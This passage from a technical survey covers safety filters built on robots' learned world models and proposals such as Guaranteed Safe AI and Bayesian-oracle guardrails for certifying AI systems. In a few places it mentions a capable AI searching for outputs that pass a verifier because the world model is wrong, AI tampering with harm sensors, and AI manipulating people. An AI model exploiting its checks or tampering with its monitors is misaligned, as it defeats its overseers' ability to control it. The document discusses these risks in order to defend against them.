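Later methods also use the model's uncertainty to decide where to collect data. Liu, Peng and colleagues try to direct exploration to the edge of the region where predictions are reliable. New data from well inside this region improve the model little, and imagined rollouts far outside it are so unrealistic that they may lead the agent toward states that don't exist.

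The driving agent earns an extra reward for reaching states where five small networks disagree. When it learns from imagined rollouts, it discards those in which at least a quarter of the steps have high disagreement. A step's disagreement counts as high if it is more than two standard deviations above the recent average for that step. This threshold is relative, so if the model becomes uncertain everywhere, the average rises and the filter may keep bad rollouts.

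*RENEW* (2026) generates pairs of imagined trajectories, starting more often from states where the model is uncertain, and corrects the model using labels for which trajectory in each pair is preferable. This avoids carrying out dangerous actions, but the labels have to come from a person or system that can determine what would really happen, and the pump-room operators couldn't provide them for the valve.

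For driving, *SAFER* (2026) notes that correcting a model outside its coverage requires experience of failures. It collects these failures in a simulator, from partly trained agents and scripted disturbances, and lets each one continue to its end. An expert labels every state with the right action and its value. Retraining the system on data from the scenarios that the first collection covered least made it safer in simulation. As with ReSim, the result carries over to real roads only if the simulated failures are realistic.

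## Safety filters built on a robot's learned world model

A safety filter checks each action before a robot carries it out, and replaces the action if a model predicts that it would make failure unavoidable. Engineers used to write these models by hand, mostly to avoid collisions. But there are no good equations for failures such as sweets sliding out of an open bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses this with a filter built on a world model learned from camera images. This latent safety filter works on the model's latent state, the list of numbers the model compresses the images into.

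The robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data were 1,000 trajectories of random movements, 150 trajectories in which a person picked up the bag safely, and 150 in which a person spilled Skittles.

### From camera images to an overridden action

An encoder turns the images into a latent state $z$, and a dynamics model predicts the next latent state $z'$ from $z$ and an action $a$. A failure classifier $\ell(z)$, trained on hand-labelled images, outputs a negative number if there are sweets on the table and a positive number otherwise.

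The classifier recognises a spill only once it has happened. If the robot has just yanked the closed end of the bag upwards, a spill may already be unavoidable although the image still looks fine. The filter therefore also needs a safety value that looks ahead:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V(z')\Big\}.$$

$V(z)$ is the lowest classifier score the robot will get from $z$ onwards if it does its best to avoid failure. Suppose the bag looks fine, with $\ell(z)=0.8$. If even the best action leads to a state with value −0.2, then $V(z)=-0.2$ and the robot can't prevent the spill. If the best action is instead to lower the bag, and this leads to a state with value 0.6, then $V(z)=0.6$.

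Control theorists call this calculation Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Solving it exactly is impractical for a latent state of many thousand numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate it with reinforcement learning. This also produces a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest value. Training takes place in imagined rollouts, so it causes no further spills.

During operation, a person or a program proposes an action, and the filter computes the value of the predicted next state. If the value is above a small threshold (0.3 for the Skittles), the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it follows the fallback policy. The robot repeats this 15 times a second.

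With a deliberately bad controller, the arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four spills, only one Skittle fell out. The filter failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer than the Skittles bags in the training data. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the method to a humanoid robot that must avoid obstacles.

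Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfectly computed value would give assurance only with respect to the training data. The value is also not a probability, so a positive value doesn't quantify the risk of a spill.

### The car that jumps to safety

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how a gap in the training data can make such a filter fail. A simulated car moves at constant speed and can only steer. It has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but no training trajectory enters the rectangle. When the model predicts a path into the rectangle, the predicted car jumps to a safe place. This is the same kind of hallucination as the ball that jumps back into play in Pong. The classifier rates the imagined scene as safe, so the filter can let the real car drive into the rectangle.

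It wouldn't help to check whether the predicted state looks familiar, because the imagined car lands in a familiar place. The unfamiliar part is the transition that took it there. The remedy of Seo and colleagues, called UNISafe, therefore examines transitions:

1. Train the world model and freeze it. Then train several small networks (ten for the car, five for a robot arm) to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each network outputs a normal distribution.
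2. Compute a score $u$ for how much the networks disagree about a transition.
3. Use recordings held out from training to choose a threshold $\epsilon$ for this score.
4. Count every transition with $u>\epsilon$ as a failure, by replacing the classifier's score with $\min\{\ell(z),\kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$ for some positive constant $\kappa$, and compute the safety value and fallback policy as before.

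If the $K$ networks predict the distributions $p_1,\dots,p_K$, the score is

$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_k p_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_k H(p_k),\qquad H(p)=-\log\int p(x)^2\,dx.$$

$H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. The score is the spread of the pooled predictions minus the average spread of the individual ones. If two networks predict the same wide distribution, the score is zero. If they predict equally narrow distributions far apart, the score is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The subtraction is meant to remove aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the outcome itself, so that the filter doesn't keep the robot away from situations that are merely noisy.

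The safety value keeps the lowest score along a path, so a safe-looking state after the jump cannot cancel the high disagreement during it. Berger and colleagues also observed a gradual drift towards familiar states, which is harder to catch because the disagreement could stay below the threshold at every step.

### What the conformal guarantee covers

Seo and colleagues choose the threshold $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction. For a task with a Jenga tower, they set aside 30 trajectories, computed the 90th percentile of the transition scores in each, and set $\epsilon$ to the 28th smallest of these 30 values. If a new trajectory comes from the same source, its value is equally likely to take any of the 31 possible ranks, so it is at or below $\epsilon$ with probability at least 28/31, or about 90%.

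This argument works for any score, however bad the networks are, but it requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 31 trajectories is equally likely. Independent recordings made under the same conditions are exchangeable, but exchangeability generally fails if the new trajectory comes from a different controller than the recordings.

The guarantee limits false alarms. With probability at least 90%, a new trajectory like the training data will have at least 90% of its transitions recognised as familiar. This probability is an average over possible calibration sets. With 30 trajectories per set, about one set in twenty gives a threshold at which fewer than roughly 80% of new trajectories meet the 90% familiarity requirement.

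The guarantee does not limit how often the filter misses an unseen hazard. If the networks always agreed exactly, every score would be zero, and so would the threshold. No familiar transition would exceed it, so the guarantee would hold, but the filter would never flag anything. To bound the misses, the engineers would need scores from the unseen hazards themselves, which they don't have. For those hazards, the filter depends on the assumption that the networks disagree wherever the world model is dangerously wrong.

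### Results with blocks and a Jenga tower

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The 3,000 training trajectories came from the same controller the filter later had to check, so the data covered the controller's behaviour well. Seo and colleagues ran each method from 1,000 starting positions.

| Method | Failed | Neither failed nor finished |
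|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter without uncertainty | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe trained only on successes | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe with a score that includes aleatoric uncertainty | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% |

Isolating epistemic uncertainty did not clearly make the robot safer, since the difference between 18% and 20% could be chance. It did help the robot finish more often.

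For the Jenga task, a real arm had to remove a block from a tower and place it on top. The training data contained 720 trajectories, including 90 failures. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower and let a filter intervene. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the earlier filter and in 8% with UNISafe. A filter that refused every action would have prevented every fall, so the rate of intervention also matters. UNISafe overrode 19% of the steps. A person was also able to play with the filter running, but that demonstration did not measure how often it blocked good moves.

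If even the fallback action has a high disagreement score, an extended version of UNISafe stops the robot and waits for a person. This works for an arm beside a Jenga tower, but not for a drone, which would fall if it switched off in mid-air.

### The earlier approach: penalising uncertainty

*MOPO* (2020) also uses a model's uncertainty to keep a controller close to the model's training data. It trains the controller in the learned model with the reward $r-\lambda u$, where $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. MOReL (2020) builds a pessimistic version of the model that discourages the controller from leaving known regions, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for real robots.

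MOPO has a theorem guaranteeing that the learned policy earns about as much reward as any policy that keeps to states and actions with low uncertainty, provided that $u$ is a valid estimate of the model's error. The theorem doesn't stop the policy from taking uncertain transitions. With $\lambda=0.5$, the penalty for a transition with $u=1$ is only 0.5, so a controller will still choose it for a reward of 10. UNISafe instead treats the transition as a failure, whatever the reward.

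Seo and colleagues trained a controller with this kind of penalty on the block task, and it failed in 63% of runs. Adding a UNISafe filter trained on the same data reduced the failure rate to 26%, but another 33% of runs were then unfinished.

### Filters that adapt to observed errors

Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe on a simulated car that enters a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

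After each step, their own filter measures the model's error as the distance $e_t$ between the predicted latent state and the one that the encoder infers from the new observation. It then uses the lowest safety value among all latent states within a radius $q_t$ of the next prediction. When predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes. In the slippery zone, the errors rose, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

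Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. The engineer chooses a target share $\alpha$ of steps on which the error may exceed the radius. The radius is roughly the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past errors, where $\alpha_t$ starts at $\alpha$ and changes after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-m_t).$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a step size. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which enlarges the radius, and a step without a miss raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss, so the long-run share of misses approaches 20% even if conditions change and the data are not exchangeable.

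A very large radius would include latent states that correspond to nothing real, so Cao and Bansal also cap it. They choose the cap from calibration trajectories, as Seo and colleagues choose their threshold, and this brings back the exchangeability assumption. Their theorem covers a run of $T$ steps. With probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the capped radius is at most

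$$\alpha+\alpha_{\text{traj}}+\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda},$$

where $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ is the share of steps in a calibration trajectory that may exceed the cap. For their simulated robot arm, $\alpha_{\text{traj}}=0.1$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}=0.05$. After 100 steps, the bound is $0.2+0.1+0.17=47\%$, and it never falls below 30%. The misses could all come just before an accident. Cao and Bansal state that the method has no formal safety guarantee, and that the filter's own interventions can break exchangeability if the calibration set contains no recoveries.

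The filter still had clear advantages in experiments. In one, a real robot arm threw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan, and the researchers replayed throws that had missed. When the model received delayed images, the filter rescued twice as many throws as the best earlier filter. In a simulated task where the world model no longer matched the observations, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, because it treated every unfamiliar state as unsafe.

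The method can only react to errors after they occur. It could help on a floor that turns slippery before the robot reaches a ledge, but in the pump room, the first large error might come when the valve opens and the room floods.

### Hazards missing from the latent state

All these filters read the latent state, so they can't respond to a hazard that the state leaves out. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a test in which a robot had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. With an ordinary colour camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. It often intervened early enough, but its fallback policy left the pan on the hotplate. With an added infrared camera, it lifted the pan every time.

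More colour video would probably not have solved this. Kim and colleagues estimate that a colour image removes about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot, compared with 80% for an infrared image. However, the robot needed the infrared camera only during training. When its model took colour images as input but was trained to reconstruct the infrared ones too, the robot also lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though at more variable temperatures.

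An encoder can also discard information about a hazard that the sensors record. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, give the example of a cart that balances a pole on a track. Suppose the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and rotation rate, which are enough to balance the pole. Two runs with different starting cart positions and speeds can then produce identical latent states and actions. In one, the cart leaves the track after 1.8 seconds, and in the other, it leaves at the opposite end after 9 seconds. The latent dynamics can be exactly right in both runs, so there is no prediction error to detect, and a filter that receives only latent states and actions cannot tell the runs apart. More data would not help unless the encoder also changed.

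Discarding information is less harmful if that information has a limited effect on safety, for example because the hidden motion dies out on its own. Mootz and colleagues define the fiber defect as the largest amount by which true safety can fall below a reference value among reachable states that share a latent state. They prove that a filter can compensate with a safety margin equal to the defect plus a term for the model's error. If the defect is infinite, no finite margin is enough.

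They also trained 30 pairs of encoders on the same 40 runs of the cart. One encoder in each pair was also trained to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. This reduced the median estimated defect from 0.80 to 0.03. The model's prediction error did not fall, so low prediction error would not have identified the better encoders. All the encoders received the true state as input, which is easier than learning from images.

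### How many safe actions a filter must refuse

If the encoder merges safe and unsafe cases, a cautious filter must refuse both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this by grouping logged transitions into cells with similar latent states and actions, then computing the overlap, which is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no logged unsafe transition must refuse every cell that contains one, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions it can refuse.

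They ran their test in a simulated maze where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block. The block's position changed between episodes and was visible only in the camera images. They compared three ways of using the safety labels and calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of hazards.

| Use of safety labels | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the world model's latent state | 96–97% | 30% | 15% |
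| Extra objective when training the world model | 94–96% | 32% | 12% |
| Separate encoder trained only on the labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% |

The trained filters refused fewer safe actions than the overlap, partly because they could distinguish cases within a cell and partly because they accepted a few hazards. The 2% limit is an average over all hazards, so the first filter could meet it while accepting 15% of the hazards caused by the block (last column). In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, this filter never both accepted the safe action and refused the dangerous one, while the filter with the separate encoder did both in 86% of pairs.

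The ball reached 72% of the reachable goals with the separate encoder, the same as without a filter, and 39% and 32% with the other two designs. It hit walls in 6% of episodes with the separate encoder, compared with at most 1% with the other two. All three designs used the same recordings, so the difference came from how the encoders were trained.

### Which failures have to be demonstrated

Adding failures to the data helps if the sensors and the encoder capture them. Seo and colleagues started with 1,000 car trajectories that stayed away from danger, then added random ones, in some of which the car hit the obstacle. The table gives each filter's accuracy on safe states averaged with its accuracy on unsafe states. Guessing would score 50%.

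| Random trajectories added | Filter without uncertainty | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |

Uncertainty helped most when failures were rare in the data. With 500 random trajectories, it no longer made a difference.

The data should also include actions that let the robot avoid failure. When Nakamura and colleagues removed all right turns from the training data of a similar car, the filter labelled states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid a collision. That mistake makes the filter too cautious, whereas leaving failures out of the data can make it too permissive.

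To limit the chance of accepting a hazard to $\delta$, conformal prediction needs at least $1/\delta-1$ calibration examples of hazards that were not used in training. That means 99 examples for a limit of 1%, and nearly a million for a limit of one in a million. Kim and colleagues used 50 real spills to calibrate a filter for a robot pouring from an opaque bottle, with a target of 12%. The filter then allowed 7 spills in 50 attempts (14%) with a full bottle. Using only a colour camera, it also refused 82% of harmless movements with an empty bottle. A touch sensor, which helped it tell full bottles from empty ones, reduced this to 40%.

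The calibration failures must also resemble the ones that will occur in use. In the maze, those failures came from random actions, but a planner may propose actions with other kinds of hazard. If some hazards are up to ten times as common among the planner's proposals as in the calibration set, a limit of 2% rises to 20%. The factor of ten is a coverage coefficient for hazards.

Spilling sweets or knocking over blocks does little damage, but flooding a pump room 99 times would do a lot. Harmless rehearsals are a poor substitute if they remove the consequence the model has to learn. Nakamura and colleagues produced their deliberately bad controller from demonstrations with a bag sealed inside so nothing could fall out. A world model trained on those recordings alone would learn that yanking the bag is safe. For the valve, the operators could build a small test rig that really floods, but they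 would then have to assume that the pump room behaves like the rig.

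## Guaranteed safe AI: proposals for certifying general AI systems with world models

Each safety filter above protects one robot in one setting. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes certifying AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people, by computing their effects in a world model. That model would have to predict the effects of actions nobody has taken, including some too dangerous to try.

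### Three components

In this framework, the world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, and the safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the model to check whether the system meets the specification, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. The AI can remain a black box, because its outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them. For an AI that designs DNA sequences, the world model would relate molecular structure to disease, and the specification would rule out sequences that could help make a pathogen.

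Formally, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The set contains more than one distribution if the modellers don't know which is right. For the pump-room valve, it would contain one distribution for the harmless drain and another for the flood. The verifier has to allow for every distribution in the set, as with the delivery robot's interval models.

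Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | none; the assumptions are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models that people wrote |
| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited |
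| 4 | models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | none; the specification must hold in every possible world |

The video models for driving and robotics are at level 1. One system can mix levels, such as a strong model of its own machinery and a weaker one of the people around it. Moving from level 1 to level 3 adds no data about the valve. But an auditor can read the assumption that the valve opens into a drain in a level 3 model and ask what evidence supports it, whereas in a neural network that assumption is hidden in the weights.

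### How often the model may be wrong

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for an imperfect model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $e$ per step, and the verifier has proved that a policy is safe for $n$ steps in the model. The policy should then be safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-e)^n.$$

Like the simulation lemma, this rule turns one-step errors into a bound for a whole run. If $e$ is one in a million, the bound is 99.99% for 100 steps but only 37% for a million steps. To get 99% over a million steps, $e$ must be about one in 100 million. Showing that $e$ is this small with the zero-event bound would require about 300 million independent steps without an error, even if every error were visible.

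Those steps also have to come from the states that the certified system will reach. If states that the model predicts poorly are ten times as common in deployment as in the data, $e$ could be ten times as large, which would lower the 99% guarantee to about 90%. As with a planner, the certified policy often doesn't exist yet during data collection, so the data have to cover every policy that the verifier might approve.

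The rule also requires $e$ to hold at each step given that the model has been right at every earlier step. The patrol that crosses one bad pipe joint at a random step has a 1% chance of error at each of its 100 steps, so the formula would give a 37% chance of safety. In fact every patrol ends in a flood, because the chance of error rises with each step completed without one, and after 99 such steps the model is certain to be wrong at the last.

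A capable AI could also search for outputs that pass the check because the model is wrong about them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, suggests requiring a proof that the approved solution is the only one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, so it cannot choose among approved outputs. This limits deliberate exploitation, but the model may still be wrong about that solution.

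### Bounding harm across all plausible theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start with a list of theories instead of a single world model. Each theory assigns probabilities to observations and to harm from each action. It also has a prior weight, $P(i)$ for theory $i$, which is its probability before any data arrive. After data $D$, the weight becomes

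$$P(i\mid D)=\frac{P(i)\,P_i(D)}{\sum_j P(j)\,P_j(D)},$$

where $P_i(D)$ is the probability that theory $i$ gave to the data.

Bengio and colleagues' guardrail uses the highest harm probability among all plausible theories, because an average weighted by theory would barely reflect the true theory's prediction if that theory's weight were small. They rank the theories by weight and count a theory as plausible if it has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true theory. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guardrail never underestimates the true probability of harm for any action.

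The proof relies on the fact that the probability of data ever pushing the true theory's weight below $\delta$ times its prior weight is at most $\delta$. If the prior weight is 0.01, the weight stays above 0.0005 with 95% confidence, so any $\alpha$ below 0.0005 keeps the true theory on the list. The observations don't have to be independent, so the result also covers an AI that chooses its actions as it learns.

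The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list with a positive weight. Nobody knows that weight, so the choice of $\alpha$ is an assumption too. With a billion equally weighted theories, 95% confidence needs an $\alpha$ below one in 20 billion. The guardrail then has to account for harms predicted by some very implausible theories.

Bengio and colleagues tested this trade-off in a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options, and an explosion ended the game if a reward exceeded a threshold. One of 1,024 equally weighted theories was true, so 95% confidence required an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of harm.

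### A theory that stays at 1%

Suppose the pump-room operators give a weight of 99% to the theory that the valve is harmless (environment A) and 1% to the theory that opening it always floods the room (environment B). A log without any openings has the same probability $L$ under both, so after a million such transitions the weight of the flood theory is

$$\frac{0.01\,L}{0.01\,L+0.99\,L}=0.01.$$

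It stays at 1% after a billion transitions as well. If the operators had started at 10%, it would have stayed at 10%.

A guardrail that averages the two theories estimates the risk of opening the valve at 1%. If the limit is 2%, it allows the robot to open the valve, based only on the number the operators chose at the start. The cautious guardrail, with $\alpha$ below 0.0005, estimates the risk at 100% and blocks the action. Its guarantee holds whichever theory is true, but the robot will never learn whether opening the valve is safe.

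Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pair of theories that is harder to separate. The harm signal means that harm has occurred under one theory, and that the sensors have recorded harm under the other. Both make the same predictions while the sensors work, so their relative weights don't change. A guardrail with a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both. If tampering with the sensors counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block even the first attempt.

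### Looking for the experiment that separates the theories

Expected information gain measures how much an experiment should reduce the uncertainty about which theory is true. For an experiment $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)=\sum_i P(i)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_i(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\bar P(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $P(i)$ is the current weight of theory $i$, $\bar P$ is the weighted average of all the theories' predictions and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If all theories predict the same outcomes with the same probabilities, the gain is zero, however random the outcomes are. A robot that maximised it would therefore ignore television static, unlike one that looks for large prediction errors.

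Another patrol has a gain of zero, and opening the valve has a gain of 0.08 bits. Suppose the operators can also open the valve by just one degree with the pump turned down. A rusted pipe would drip in half of these tests and a sound pipe in 1% of them. Each test has a gain of about 0.02 bits, a quarter of the gain from opening the valve fully, without the risk of a flood. Ten tests without a drip would reduce the weight of the flood theory from 1% to about 0.001%.

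Using this criterion alone can lead operators to choose the wrong experiment. If two equally likely theories make different predictions about how quickly a gauge responds, a test that shows which is right gains a full bit of information, twelve times as much as opening the valve. But it does not strengthen a safety claim about floods. For such a claim, the operators should choose the experiment expected to lower the bound on harm the most, among those whose own risk is acceptable under every plausible theory.

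### Experiments too dangerous to run

Sometimes no acceptable experiment can distinguish between the theories. For example, it would be unacceptable to release a designed virus to see whether it spreads, or to black out a country to test a grid controller. The framework includes several techniques that can be used instead of such tests, and each relies on its own assumption.

Engineers can test components separately. If two redundant detectors each fail at most once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in a million uses. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,700 faultless tests of each detector, compared with three million tests of the complete system. But if the detectors share a power supply that fails once in 10,000 uses, they fail together at least 100 times as often as calculated, and testing them separately may not reveal this.

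Established science can replace a test if the specification also keeps the system within conditions where the science is known to be accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues caution that even perfect physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells, which have to come from data.

People's behaviour is hard to predict, so the model can allow a set of possible behaviours, and the proof must then show that the system is safe under each. A pedestrian who is 10 metres from the road and runs at most 5 metres per second can't reach it in less than two seconds, whatever they intend. That maximum speed comes from outside the logged data. The set has to be wide enough to include everyone, but if it is too wide, the car may never be allowed to move.

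A monitor can also restrict where the system operates by checking whether observations still match the model and handing over to a backup controller if they don't. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier only has to show, about two steps ahead, that the backup could still recover. The safety claim then depends on how the backup performs in emergencies, which are rare in ordinary operating data.

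Certifying a system for a short period makes each proof easier. But 10,000 periods of 100 steps carry the same total risk as a single run of a million steps, unless the operators use what they observe in each period to correct the model before the next.

### Is the world too complex to model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats cannot be achieved in the near term. Proofs apply to symbols, which may not match the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software, but it covered only faults in the program, not the landing itself. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions.

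Dickson also doubts that anyone could build the necessary models or measure the state of the world well enough to use them. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A proof about a DNA synthesiser would also have to apply to the physical machine, including any hidden defects. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware for this last problem.

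Ammann's main reply is that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, to rule out infection by a virus, one could refuse its sequence if any of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but it doesn't require simulating a body. It still requires reliable knowledge of how those proteins interact, and it covers only harm that depends on entering cells this way. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says modelling biology for such proofs is far beyond the state of the art.

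Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, this would show that accurate enough models are possible. This offers limited reassurance, because an attacker needs an accurate model of only one plan that works, whereas a certificate has to cover everything the AI might do. Their stronger argument is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and using a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

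Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replied in the comments on Dickson's post that the physics of everyday life is already known and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. A commenter objected that scientists rarely derive large-scale behaviour from fundamental physics and mostly rely on measurements at that scale. If so, a model built on physics still depends on which measurements people made and under what conditions.

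The two sides are closer on where the approach applies. Ammann considers it suitable for power grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, and unsuitable for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. But Ammann also wants to contain AI systems that might manipulate people, which is a problem that depends on how individuals react. In a comment on Ammann's reply, one reader asked how anyone would build a cautious but sound model of human psychology. A model that allowed every possible human reaction would rule out almost any message.

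### What ARIA funded and what it stopped

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed these ideas with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The programme had three strands: tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning, and applications. In April 2025, nine teams were starting work on guarantees for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

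The machine-learning strand would have given £18 million to one non-profit organisation, but ARIA stopped it shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that AI had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would probably be developed without it. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected.

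Ammann, who took over as director, set out the new plan in the May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. It moves the £18 million to the tools and gives a second reason for the change. The programme had hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper, but timely agreement now looked less likely. The new aim is to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million call for three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. One central partner will then attack each verified system to look for weaknesses, according to ARIA's programme page.

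Software avoids much of the data problem because people wrote the rules that determine what a program does next. A proof about a program still depends on assumptions about the hardware and the attackers, and according to the thesis, human reviewers will concentrate on specifications and assumptions like these. The thesis also describes a planned move to physical systems such as energy and transport, which will again require data. ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand before choosing a team for its main phase, so the decision is not evidence about whether learned world models can support guarantees.

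### Learning and verifying at the same time

Most of these proposals verify a model that already exists. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) instead proposes that an agent learn and verify its world model in one continuous loop. As the model changes, a verifier rechecks whether the agent's policy meets its specification, allowing for the model's estimated error. If the safety margin becomes too small, the verifier can reject a policy change, steer exploration towards the critical region or request more data.

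Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a rarely used shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. Delgrange calls a world model "coverage-calibrated" if it keeps track of where its predictions can be trusted.

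In unfamiliar surroundings, a language model would write a small program to serve as the world model. A verifier would check the program against the specification, and the language model would correct it. The robot would then act, gather new experience and repeat the process. Because the verifier doesn't compare the program with the actual warehouse, a program that leaves out the forklifts can pass, and only new observations can correct the omission.

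The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Delgrange notes that current estimates of a model's error often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment, and neither assumption holds for the shortcut. Even if a verifier correctly marked the route, the developers would still need a way to get the missing data. Sending the robot down the shortcut could cause the collision that the specification forbids. A camera at the entrance could record the forklifts for a week without that risk, but it wouldn't show how their drivers react to a robot.
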